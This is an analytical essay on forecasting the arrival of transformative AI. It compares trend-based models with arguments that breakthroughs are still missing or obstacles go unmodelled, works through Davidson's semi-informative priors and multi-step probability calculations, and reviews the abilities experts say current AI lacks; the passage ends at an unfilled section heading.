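# Missing breakthroughs and unmodelled obstacles in forecasts of transformative AI

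## Two arguments for expecting transformative AI later

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. Some of the most discussed forecasts of its arrival come from models that extend measured trends, such as the growth of computing power, and the earliest of these forecasts are now for the late 2020s. Other forecasters expect it later. They argue that AI still needs several separate discoveries, which growth in computing power will not supply, and that every model leaves out obstacles that will turn up on the way. Either argument could be wrong, and models can also leave out things that would make transformative AI arrive sooner.

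### Ability and effect

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. AGI and transformative AI can arrive years apart, because transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities.

Suppose that in March a company finishes training a system that can do nearly every desk job, including tax accounting, patent law and chip design, for less than the workers' wages. The system is AGI as soon as it works, but only the company's own staff have used it. The law still requires a human signature on an audit, hospitals have not bought the system, and national output is about the same in March as in February. The system becomes transformative only once firms have reorganized their work around it, which could take anywhere from two to thirty years.

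Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, divide this path into three stages: the capability exists, organisations deploy it, and society begins to change measurably. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. The RAND team warn against assuming the same lag for AI, since software spreads through the cloud almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system might help with its own deployment. Still, a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

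Transformative AI could also come before AGI. A system with large gaps in its abilities would not be AGI, but it might still transform the economy if it were good enough at the work that matters most, such as scientific research. Whether that can happen is one of the main points in dispute.

### Timelines and the models behind them

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. A well-known example comes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. According to a review of older forecasts by the research group Epoch AI, the report gives transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median, the date by which the probability reaches one half, is 2052. The tails are the unlikely early and late ends of the distribution, here a 10% chance of arrival by 2031 and a 22%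 chance of arrival after 2100 or never.

The single date 2052 leaves out both the early and late tails of the forecast. This matters for any argument that AI will come later, because such an argument might shift the whole distribution, or it might make very late dates more likely while barely changing the probability of early ones. The difference would matter a good deal to a government worried about being caught unprepared.

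A forecasting model turns measurable quantities into a distribution of this kind. Cotra's model first estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, using biological anchors such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime or all the computation that evolution performed in producing the brain. These anchors range from about 10^24 to about 10^52 operations. The model then estimates how much computation a project could afford in each future year, given cheaper hardware, more efficient algorithms and a growing willingness to spend. The forecast date is the year in which the affordable amount passes the required amount.

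In its barest form the calculation fits on one line. Let $R$ be the computation required, $C_0$ the amount affordable today after allowing for better algorithms, and $g$ the factor by which that amount grows each year. The waiting time in years is

$$T = \frac{\log(R/C_0)}{\log g}$$

If $C_0 = 10^{27}$ and growth is tenfold each year (both figures are invented), the wait is three years for a requirement of $10^{30}$ operations and eight years for $10^{35}$. A forecaster who is unsure about $R$ assigns probabilities to many values of it, and the formula converts these into probabilities for different dates. The formula has no term for a discovery that may or may not come, or for a war, a new law or a credit crisis.

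The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, instead based its original model on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the model used those measurements to forecast a date for the Automated Coder, the milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

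The result of such a procedure is the model output. The all-things-considered forecast is the forecaster's own distribution after correcting for whatever the model leaves out. The two can differ a lot. When Epoch AI's staff weighted older forecasts by how much they trusted them, the combined median was 2089 for explicit models and 2045 for forecasts from overall judgment. Some of that gap may come from Epoch AI using a different averaging method for each group. But the judgment-based forecasts were earlier, so correcting a model does not necessarily push the date back.

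### What "later" is later than

The forecasts published in 2026 span decades. At the short end, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. On Metaculus, a platform that pools its users' predictions, the median for AGI was about 2033 early in the year, according to Sarma and colleagues, though its test for AGI is easier to meet than many definitions. AI Impacts, a research group, asked 1,580 AI researchers when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2042 (Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026), down from 2047 in the previous round, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes. The latest dates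 come from the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, said 2047.

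Some of this spread comes from wording. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2042 to 2098, although machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job. The panel's 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the unconditional median is later than 2050.

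AI Impacts collected its responses in December 2024, and the researchers would probably name a year earlier than 2042 today. The median respondent then expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd (2026) makes this comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found most of them too slow on capabilities. The same forecasters were right to expect no large effect on output or employment by now.

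The evidence for short timelines is no firmer. Lifland and colleagues rely most on a METR report of November 2026, which estimated that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence for that estimate. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objected that the report "is missing too much". Forecasts also shift quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 after three months.

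"Later" here means later than the dates from trend models, which cluster around the end of this decade. It does not necessarily mean later than 2050, because the experts who gave that year relied on overall judgment, and many may already have allowed for missing discoveries and unforeseen delays.

### The breakthrough argument

A breakthrough here means a discovery that makes possible an ability that more compute, data and routine engineering would not have produced in the period considered. This is narrower than everyday usage. A training method that gets the same result with a tenth of the computation does not qualify, because trend models already include such gains in the steady improvement of algorithms. Whether something counts as a breakthrough also depends on the period. If scaling up known methods would produce an ability in 2060, a breakthrough is needed only to have it sooner, such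 as by 2035.

The argument has four premises:

1. Today's AI lacks some of the abilities that transformative AI needs, and each missing ability needs its own discovery.
2. The discoveries are independent: learning that one has arrived does not change the probability of the others.
3. They will arrive no faster than comparable discoveries did in the past.
4. Large economic effects wait for the last of them.

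The first premise sets how many discoveries are needed. If they are independent, a forecaster can multiply their separate probabilities, so each extra discovery lowers the chance of having them all by a given year. The historical rate of discovery determines each probability, and under the last premise, the date of transformative AI depends on the slowest discovery. The conclusion weakens if any of these premises fails. For example, one general method might supply three abilities at once, AI might speed up the research, or a system with gaps might transform the economy before the last discovery is made.

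Epoch AI interprets the disagreement among older models similarly. Some models use base rates and leave out the details of AI. Tom Davidson's report, for example, bases its forecast on how long the field has gone without success. These models put substantial probability on dates centuries away, and Epoch AI thinks those late tails mostly represent futures that require several unforeseen breakthroughs. Models that extend known trends have much thinner tails.

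Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers a question related to the first premise. Some 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental discovery, 19.4% thought current methods are enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. The sample is small, and needing one discovery is a weaker claim than needing several. Two thirds of the same researchers believed that AGI already exists or will within five years. At least 19 people must therefore think both that AGI takes a fundamental discovery and that it is not far off. Believing that something is missing is evidently not enough to make a forecast late, so the argument also needs its other premises.

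### The obstacle argument

This argument is shorter:

1. Every forecasting model omits factors that affect the date.
2. Taken together, the omitted factors delay transformative AI more than they hasten it.

Hardly anyone would deny the first premise. Sarma and colleagues, for example, say that their analysis largely assumes that investment and improvement will continue, and they list a technical plateau, a shortage of compute, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation as things that could stop them. But a forecaster who knows only that the model leaves things out can't tell whether its dates are too early or too late. The right response is a wider distribution, with more probability on early dates as well as late ones.

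The second premise makes this an argument for later transformative AI. It appeals to ordinary experience with projects, where a plan lists the steps someone thought of and the steps nobody thought of usually add time. It is less clear that AI forecasts behave like project plans, because they also omit things that would speed up progress. Lifland and colleagues reported that even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to the AI-driven speed-up that they inferred from METR's figures three months later.

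A person can accept either argument and reject the other. A researcher who thinks that three discoveries are missing can include all three in her model as explicit steps and decide that the factors she leaves out roughly cancel out. Her forecast would then be late without relying on the obstacle argument. A colleague might think that current methods are sufficient and still add five years to his forecast because he expects a credit crunch or a conflict over chip supplies to delay the data centres. Proof that known methods can supply every missing ability would refute her argument without affecting his.

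The two arguments overlap. A plain trend model has no term for discoveries, so missing discoveries are among the factors it omits. A forecaster who accepts both arguments can add missing discoveries to the model or allow for them when correcting its forecast for omitted factors, but doing both counts the same delay twice.

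## How the number of missing breakthroughs changes the odds

Each extra independent discovery that transformative AI requires lowers the odds. The size of the drop depends on how likely each discovery is, which nobody knows, and on whether people can pursue the discoveries at the same time.

### Discoveries with a known rate

Suppose, to begin with, that the rate is no mystery. A discovery takes five years on average, and its chance of arriving in the next month is always the same, however long people have already waited. The waiting time then follows an exponential distribution, in which the chance that the discovery has still not come after $t$ years is $e^{-t/5}$. The chance that it comes within ten years is

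$$1-e^{-10/5}=1-0.1353=0.8647,$$

or 86%.

Now suppose that AGI needs four such discoveries and that a separate team starts on each today. A forecast in which several steps are all necessary, but can happen in any order, is called a conjunctive model. The chance that all four teams finish within ten years is $0.8647^4=0.559$, or about 56%.

The odds are much worse if each discovery builds on the one before, so that work on it can't begin until its predecessor is complete. This is a sequential model. To find the answer, imagine an endless chain of discoveries that each take five years on average. The number that arrive in ten years follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of $10/5=2$. A chain of four is incomplete if that number is zero, one, two or three, so the chance of completing it is

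$$1-e^{-2}\left(1+2+\frac{2^2}{2!}+\frac{2^3}{3!}\right)=1-0.857=0.143,$$

or 14%. The same two calculations give these chances of having everything within ten years:

| Discoveries needed | All pursued at once | One after another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 3 | 65% | 32% |
| 4 | 56% | 14% |
| 5 | 48% | 5% |

Four discoveries in a chain take 20 years on average. Four pursued at once take about 10.4 years, the sum of average waits of 5/4 years for the first, 5/3 for the second, 5/2 for the third and 5 for the last. Real research would presumably fall in between. If the four discoveries form two separate chains of two, for example, the chance of making all four within ten years is 35%.

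So a forecaster could believe that exactly four discoveries are missing and still think AGI is more likely than not within a decade. The odds also depend on how long each discovery takes. If the average is ten years instead of five, the 56% falls to 16% and the 14% falls to 2%.

A known rate also means that years of failure don't change the expected wait. After 64 years without the discovery, the average remaining wait is still five years. Hardly anyone would accept this, and in practice people would conclude that the problem was harder than they had thought.

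### Discoveries of unknown difficulty

The traditional way to estimate the chance of success after a run of failures is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes that every year of research has the same chance of success, and that before work begins all values of that chance between 0 and 1 are equally probable. After $n$ years of failure, Bayes' theorem then gives the next year a $1/(n+2)$ chance of success. This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the fraction of successes.

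Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), applied the rule to AGI. He dated the start of the field to the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2020 there had been 64 years of failure. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the following year and a 20% chance by 2036.

Davidson rejected this figure because the rule implies that the Dartmouth researchers should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. His later piece, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, points out that the rule would also have given the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year. People had good reasons to doubt both outcomes from the start, but the rule doesn't take those reasons into account.

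His generalised version adds one:

$$P(\text{success next year})=\frac{1}{N+n/v}$$

Here $1/N$ is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of serious effort, and reflects how hard the problem looked in advance. The number $v$, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, controls how quickly failure changes the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example with a first-trial probability of 1/100. After 100 failed years, the chance for the next year falls to 1/200 if $v=1$, but only to 1/110 if $v=10$. Davidson mostly used $v=1$, which gives an even chance of success within the first $N-1$ years.

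Past failure lowers the estimated chance of success by less when early success already seemed unlikely. Davidson imagines a traveller in an unfamiliar country where it hasn't rained for ten days. If the traveller initially put the chance of rain each day at 1/2, the estimate would now be 1/12, whereas an initial estimate of 1/50 would have fallen only to 1/60.

Davidson chose a first-trial probability for AGI by looking at several kinds of comparable event. He listed 11 ambitious technologies that a scientific field had set out to build and eventually did, with a median completion time of 75 years. He tried to allow for the failures that this list leaves out. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year, though he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He also reasoned that the probability for AGI should be below 1/130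 because technologies that transform work and society are rare. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, and called all of these arguments fairly weak.

One more formula turns the yearly chance into a chance over several years. With $v=1$, the next year fails with probability $(N+n-1)/(N+n)$. Multiplying this by the corresponding fraction for each later year cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of success within the next $m$ years is therefore

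$$\frac{m}{N+n+m-1}.$$

For $N=300$, $n=64$ and $m=16$ this is 16/379, or 4.2%. More realistic expectations at the start have cut Laplace's 20% to about a fifth.

That 4.2% is based only on calendar years. When Davidson ran the calculation on growth in research effort instead, his central estimate was 8%, and when he used growth in the computation behind the largest AI systems, it was 15%. His overall estimate was 8%, which he calculated would fall to 4.6% if 2025 passed without AGI. He meant these numbers as a starting point for someone who had been in isolation since 1956 and knew only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. They leave out all evidence of what AI systems can do, which makes them far too uninformed to serve as forecasts for 2026, but they are useful here because they isolate the effect of the number of steps.

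A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected to the framework because there is no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one whose probability bears on all the later ones. Davidson has answered this kind of complaint by saying that the framework doesn't need trials, since the formula can instead describe how uncertain someone is about the total effort AGI will take. He argued that other reasonable curves with the same starting assumptions would change the result by less than a factor of two. He admitted that the argument isn't conclusive.

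### When nobody knows how many steps remain

Many definitions of AGI require a list of abilities. A system that can do virtually any cognitive task must be able to teach, plan and do research, and each of these might need its own advance. To allow for this, Davidson built a conjunctive model in which each advance has its own first-trial probability and its own record of failure. The chance of AGI by a given year is the product of the chances that each advance has been made by then.

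Davidson then had to decide how hard each step should be. The technologies he based his 1/300 estimate on had probably needed several advances too, so he thought the estimate already allowed for AGI needing more than one. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in the first 100 years of research. He kept this 25% fixed as he divided AGI into more steps, so he had to make each step easier. With two steps, each has a first-trial probability of about 1/100, and with ten, about 1/17.

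The last column below shows his results. The two columns before it come from applying the formula above to each step, and they match his figures to within about 0.1 percentage points.

| Steps in total | Chance of AGI by 2020, as seen from 1956 | Chance by 2036, as seen from 1956 | Chance by 2036 if AGI has not arrived by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6% | 21.1% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 20.0% | 5.4% |
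| 100 | 11.6% | 17.8% | 6.9% |

Adding steps slightly raises the chance of AGI by 2036. If AGI requires many steps, it is very unlikely to arrive in the first few years, because at least one step will almost certainly be incomplete. But the total probability for the century is still 25%, so a lower probability in the early years means a higher one in later years, including 2020 to 2036.

Davidson got a stronger version of the same pattern from a sequential model, in which researchers can complete at most one step a year. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI stays low for longer and overtakes the one-step model's chance only after about 50 years. From then on, the two differ by less than a factor of two. Putting four discoveries in sequence made a larger difference in the earlier calculation, cutting the odds from 56% to 14%, because all four were still to come and each was as hard in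 the chain as outside it. In Davidson's model, the chain may be almost complete by 2020, and he made its steps easier to keep the total chance of AGI over the century at 25%.

Someone who believes in missing breakthroughs could object to the fixed 25%. If AGI has more parts than the technologies in Davidson's comparison, its chance of arriving within a century should be lower. Suppose AGI takes two steps, each as hard as he assumed all of AGI to be, with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The chance of AGI in the first century then drops from 25% to 6%, and the chance by 2036 drops from 4.2% to 1.4%. So whether an extra step lowers the odds depends on whether it adds a new difficulty or only describes part of the old one in more detail.

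Davidson accepted in principle that a forecaster who thinks AGI is unusually complicated should lower the first-trial probability before dividing AGI into steps. He also described an extreme case with 100 steps, a first-trial probability of 1/1000 for AGI as a whole, and the chance over 500 years, rather than 100, held fixed. By the same formula, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 0.1%. He thought it reasonable to give some weight to this view, which implies that a century of research had almost no chance of success, but unreasonable to be confident in it.

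### When several steps are still missing

According to the breakthrough argument, several of AGI's many parts are still missing. This is a stronger claim than that AGI has many parts. Davidson treated this case only in an appendix because it requires the kind of judgment about current AI research that he had set out to avoid.

He gave each step a first-trial probability of one half, the optimistic value in Laplace's own rule, and assumed that researchers had worked on all the steps for 64 years without solving any of them. With $N=2$, the chance of solving one step in the next $m$ years is $m/(n+1+m)$. For $k$ independent steps it is

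$$\left(\frac{m}{n+1+m}\right)^k.$$

For 2036, $n=64$ and $m=16$, so the fraction is 16/81, or 20%. For 2120 it is 100/165, or 61%. Raising these to successive powers gives Davidson's table:

| Steps still unsolved in 2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All solved by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| All solved by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

Requiring several missing steps lowers the near-term odds of AGI sharply, even though each step starts with an even chance of success in its first year, but it lowers the long-term odds much less. With three missing steps, AGI is very unlikely by 2036 but still has more than a one in five chance of arriving by 2120. This kind of argument is therefore much stronger against AGI in the next decade or two than against AGI this century.

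This differs from the earlier result, in which 100 steps were no worse than one, because the forecaster knows different things about 2020 in the two calculations. The earlier one uses only the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2020, which means that at least one step was unsolved, but perhaps only one.

In the two-step case, each step has a 39% chance of being complete by 2020. Given that they aren't both complete, there is a 56% chance that only one is left and a 44% chance that both are. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.9% if one step is left and 0.8% if both are. Weighting these by 56% and 44% gives Davidson's 5.4%, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that one step is already complete. Learning that both steps remain therefore lowers the chance from 5.4% to 0.8%.

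The 100-step model works the same way. Its steps are so easy that on average only two or three are left by 2020, and there is a 29% chance that only one is left. Most of the 6.9% comes from that case.

A forecaster who is unsure how many steps remain should therefore average over the possible numbers rather than pick the most likely one. Suppose she gives a 75% chance to three remaining steps and a 25% chance to one. Davidson's table then implies a probability of AGI by 2036 of $0.75\times0.8\%+0.25\times20\%$, or about 5.6%. About nine tenths of that comes from the one-step case, even though she thinks it much less likely. To defend a very low number, she would have to nearly rule out the possibility that only one step remains, not just argue that several probably do.

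### How long people have been trying

The table assumes that work on every missing step began in 1956. Researchers started on some problems much later, either because nobody had thought of them before or because no computer could have run a serious attempt. Davidson mentioned that the probability could also be low if researchers had attempted a step for only about five years, but did not model this case.

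The figures below are a new calculation with his formula, not results from his report. If researchers have attempted three unsolved steps for 64 years, the chance of solving all three in the next ten years is $(10/75)^3$, or 0.2%. If they have attempted them for only five years, the chance is $(10/16)^3$, or 24%, which is about a hundred times higher.

However, most of the 24% comes from the first-trial probability of one half. After 64 years of failure that starting assumption has little influence left. After five years it still dominates. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, warned about exactly this situation: the rule does worst when there is reason to expect a long wait and the record of failure is short. Lower first-trial probabilities change the ten-year chance for three steps as follows:

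| Years of failed attempts | First-trial probability 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 7% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 3% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.05% |

A first-trial probability of 1/50 means an even chance of success within 49 years, which is not extreme for a major discovery. Under that assumption, young problems are only about seven times more promising than old ones, and the chance of all three being solved within ten years is still very low. Davidson was right that recent problems can also lead to a low forecast, provided they looked hard from the beginning. To get close to 24%, a forecaster needs some positive reason to expect quick success.

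Sevilla and Erdil also addressed a smaller defect in Laplace's rule: it gives different answers depending on whether one counts in years or months. They modelled discoveries as arriving at a constant but unknown rate. After $T$ years without success, the chance of none in the next $t$ years is then $(1+t/T)^{-1}$, whatever the unit. Under this formula, the chance that three steps all succeed within ten years is 30% after five years of failure and 0.2% after 64. So the choice of unit matters somewhat for a new problem but hardly matters for an old one. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the formula is still as optimistic about new problems as Laplace's.

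Their version also shows why a problem's age matters so much. The answer depends only on the ratio of the time ahead to the time already spent. Ten years is twice the time already spent on a five-year-old problem, but less than a sixth of the time spent on a 64-year-old one.

Time may not be the right thing to count. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a post from the Global Priorities Project, applies similar reasoning to the resources spent on a problem. If people don't know even roughly how hard the problem is, the chance that one more unit of effort solves it is roughly inversely proportional to the effort already spent, and each doubling of total effort is about equally promising. Total effort doubles quickly in a growing field. Davidson's central assumption was that the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year, which would multiply the total work ever done on an old problem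 by 2.8 in ten years. With effort in place of time, Sevilla and Erdil's formula then gives a 27% chance that three problems from 1956 will all be solved within the decade, and the problems' age no longer lowers the odds.

Davidson rejected this way of counting because, if effort kept growing exponentially, the chance of success in the next year would be as high after a thousand years of failure as it was before. He preferred to count each 1% increase in total effort as one trial. Steady growth then produces the same number of trials every year, and an old problem looks nearly as unpromising as it does when each calendar year counts as one trial. His objection is convincing over a thousand years but less so over ten, particularly for a problem on which most of the work is recent. A forecaster could reasonably choose any estimate between the two answers.

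*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who can't tell whether an attempt failed because the problem is hard or because the approach was bad. Davidson's formula treats every failed year as evidence that the problem is hard. If a field spent most of those years on one poor approach, that evidence is weaker, and 64 years of failure might deserve no more weight than 20.

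By contrast, success on other steps does not change the model's odds for the remaining ones. This follows from the assumption that steps are independent, which Davidson called fairly unrealistic and many critics of the argument reject. The assumption has some merit. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* points out that a single sub-question can contain nearly all the difficulty of a problem, in which case progress on the rest helps little. But Davidson gave an extreme example in which AGI had originally required 1,000 steps and researchers had already solved 997 of them. The model would still give the last three a 0.8% chance of being solved by 2036, the same as if none of the others had been solved.

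## Which abilities are said to be missing, and whether each needs a new discovery

The odds of AGI within a decade depend heavily on whether one discovery is missing or several. People who say something is missing disagree about what it is, and they have not shown that AI needs it.

### Who says what is missing

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said in an interview that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", and named continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term reasoning and planning (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). He said that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but that if pushed he would bet against it. At Davos the same month, he added learning from only a few examples (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level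 intelligence really is*). In February he stressed consistency (Sharma, *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*). *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) gives his spring list of missing abilities and his later dates for human-level AI.

| When | What Hassabis said was missing | When he expected AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency, inventing hypotheses | 3 to 5 years |
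| January 2026 | Continual learning, memory, learning from few examples, long-term planning, original theories | 5 to 10 years |
| February 2026 | Consistency, continual learning, long-term planning, creativity | 5 to 8 years |
| April and May 2026 | Continual learning, memory, reasoning, consistency | Around 2030 |
| October 2026 | Originality on the level of Einstein's | 2 to 3 years |

The last row comes from a Wall Street Journal profile, which Mint reprinted as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. In it, Hassabis said he was "updating nearer and nearer". His forecasts did move nearer during 2026, but his January 2025 forecast already pointed to 2028 to 2030, and the new one points to 2028 or 2029.

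Hassabis names about five missing abilities and expects one or two breakthroughs to supply them. So he does not accept the first premise of the breakthrough argument, that each missing ability needs its own discovery. He also expects whatever is missing to be found within about three years, so anyone who cites his list to support a late forecast is leaving out part of his view.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, is far more pessimistic about present methods. He left Meta in November 2025 to found a company, AMI Labs, and told the Davos audience that large language models will never reach human-level intelligence. He thinks they lack a world model, an internal means of predicting what will happen next and what an action would cause. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that in July he was still calling language models a dead end. Hassabis, by contrast,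 is sure that large models of the present kind will be a key component of AGI, and is unsure only whether they will be the sole one.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, identified one missing ability, generalisation, in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said models generalise much worse than people and need far more practice to learn a skill. He thought the field had moved from an age of scaling back to an age of research, and he expected a system that learns as well as a human in 5 to 20 years.

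Others think the main ideas are already known. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a Davos discussion transcribed by the World Economic Forum that models good at coding and AI research help build the next generation, which is better at both. He found it very hard to see this taking longer than a few years. By September, Greg Brockman of OpenAI was saying that AGI had arrived, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that models had lacked context and know-how in many fields, but that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*). All three work for companies that sell such models, and LeCun's company is developing the alternative.

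In surveys, researchers have leaned towards the view that something is missing. In the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's panel report of March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In the later Cybernews survey, a smaller share, 52.4%, thought that AGI needs a fundamental discovery, but the two surveys asked different questions. A researcher could doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI and still expect ordinary improvements in training to supply what is missing.

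### What AI does instead

A step is necessary if AGI can't be reached without it. To show that a missing ability requires a breakthrough, a critic has to establish that AI lacks the ability, that no other method can substitute for it, and that known methods won't produce it in time. Most of the lists of missing abilities establish only the first point, usually by comparing AI with people.

One ability said to be missing is continual learning, in which a system keeps changing as it gains experience. A tax accountant in her second year has learned on the job which clients forget receipts and which deductions cause trouble. Developers, by contrast, train a model and then freeze its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Hassabis described the result as "kind of frozen", as quoted in Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*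 (2026).

A frozen model can still use new information, either from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, or from notes that it writes and later rereads. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he wants a model that experience actually changes, and that nobody has solved this yet. He added that DeepMind's game-playing systems had done it in their narrow domain. Making the technique work outside games might take a new idea or a lot of engineering.

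Notes have limits. Suppose that a job produces 20,000 words of relevant material a day and the context window holds 700,000 (both figures are invented). The window fills up after 35 working days, and the system then has to decide what to keep. Hassabis made the same point when he asked for systems that store only what is important. Rereading the notes also takes computation every time, which matters because AGI has to do the work at no greater cost than a person. And some of what the accountant has learned is hard to write down.

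Still, there is now good evidence that a frozen model can learn a new task quickly. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules by trial and error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, gives the model's score as 99.9%. On the same page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

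This result bears directly on Sutskever's complaint and on LeCun's view that intelligence means solving new problems without prior training. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) presents LeCun's view alongside those of two DeepMind researchers. The software company MindStudio objected that OpenAI had run the test with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, while older models in the comparison had no such help. The objection is fair, but the adapter is also the most interesting part of the result for judging whether a new discovery is necessary, because the text it carried over did the job of a human player's memory. The games are short, however, and a frozen model with notes might match a person for an afternoon but fall behind over a year. The ARC Prize team also cautioned that a perfect score isn't proof of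 general intelligence.

Long-term planning means pursuing a goal through many dependent steps and revising the plan as things go wrong. In February Hassabis said that systems could plan over the short term but not the long term. Nine months later an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Many copies that divide the work and test one another's code can substitute for a single model that keeps track of the whole plan.

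It is a favourable case, since programmers have written many operating systems and it is immediately clear whether a program runs. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a messier one. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, told the same model to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. That is an impressive start, but Hassabis's criticism concerns whether the model could run the business for a year and notice in month five that the customers want something else.

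LeCun's world model is harder to assess. He argues that an agent can't plan unless it can predict the consequences of its actions. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that the predictor must be a separate kind of system trained on video, like the one his company intends to build. A model that writes working software for eight days must already predict fairly well what its code will do. A gap in prediction is most plausible for the physical world, and even there Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score at controlling a simulated two-armed robot. AGI, as defined here, concerns cognitive tasks, so an AI that lacked physical skill could still qualify. Hassabis includes physical intelligence in his definition, which makes his list longer.

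Consistency is also said to be missing. Hassabis complained that models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still fail at elementary problems phrased in a certain way. A person who is good at hard problems in a field rarely fails at easy ones. The usual substitute for consistency is to have another model review the answer or a program test it. Mollick thinks the unevenness of Fable 5.2 is no longer about simple errors, and finds what remains harder to describe. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's November model brilliant at extremely hard problems but poor at working out what its user wanted, a fault he had thought was gone. Because earlier models had largely overcome that fault, it probably reflects how OpenAI trained this one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to work on making the next releases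 easier to deal with, and nobody involved seems to be waiting for a new discovery to fix these problems.

Most items on the list have not been proven necessary. The strongest case is for learning over months of work, because the substitutes have clear limits and the successes so far have lasted hours or days.

### Earlier claims of the same kind

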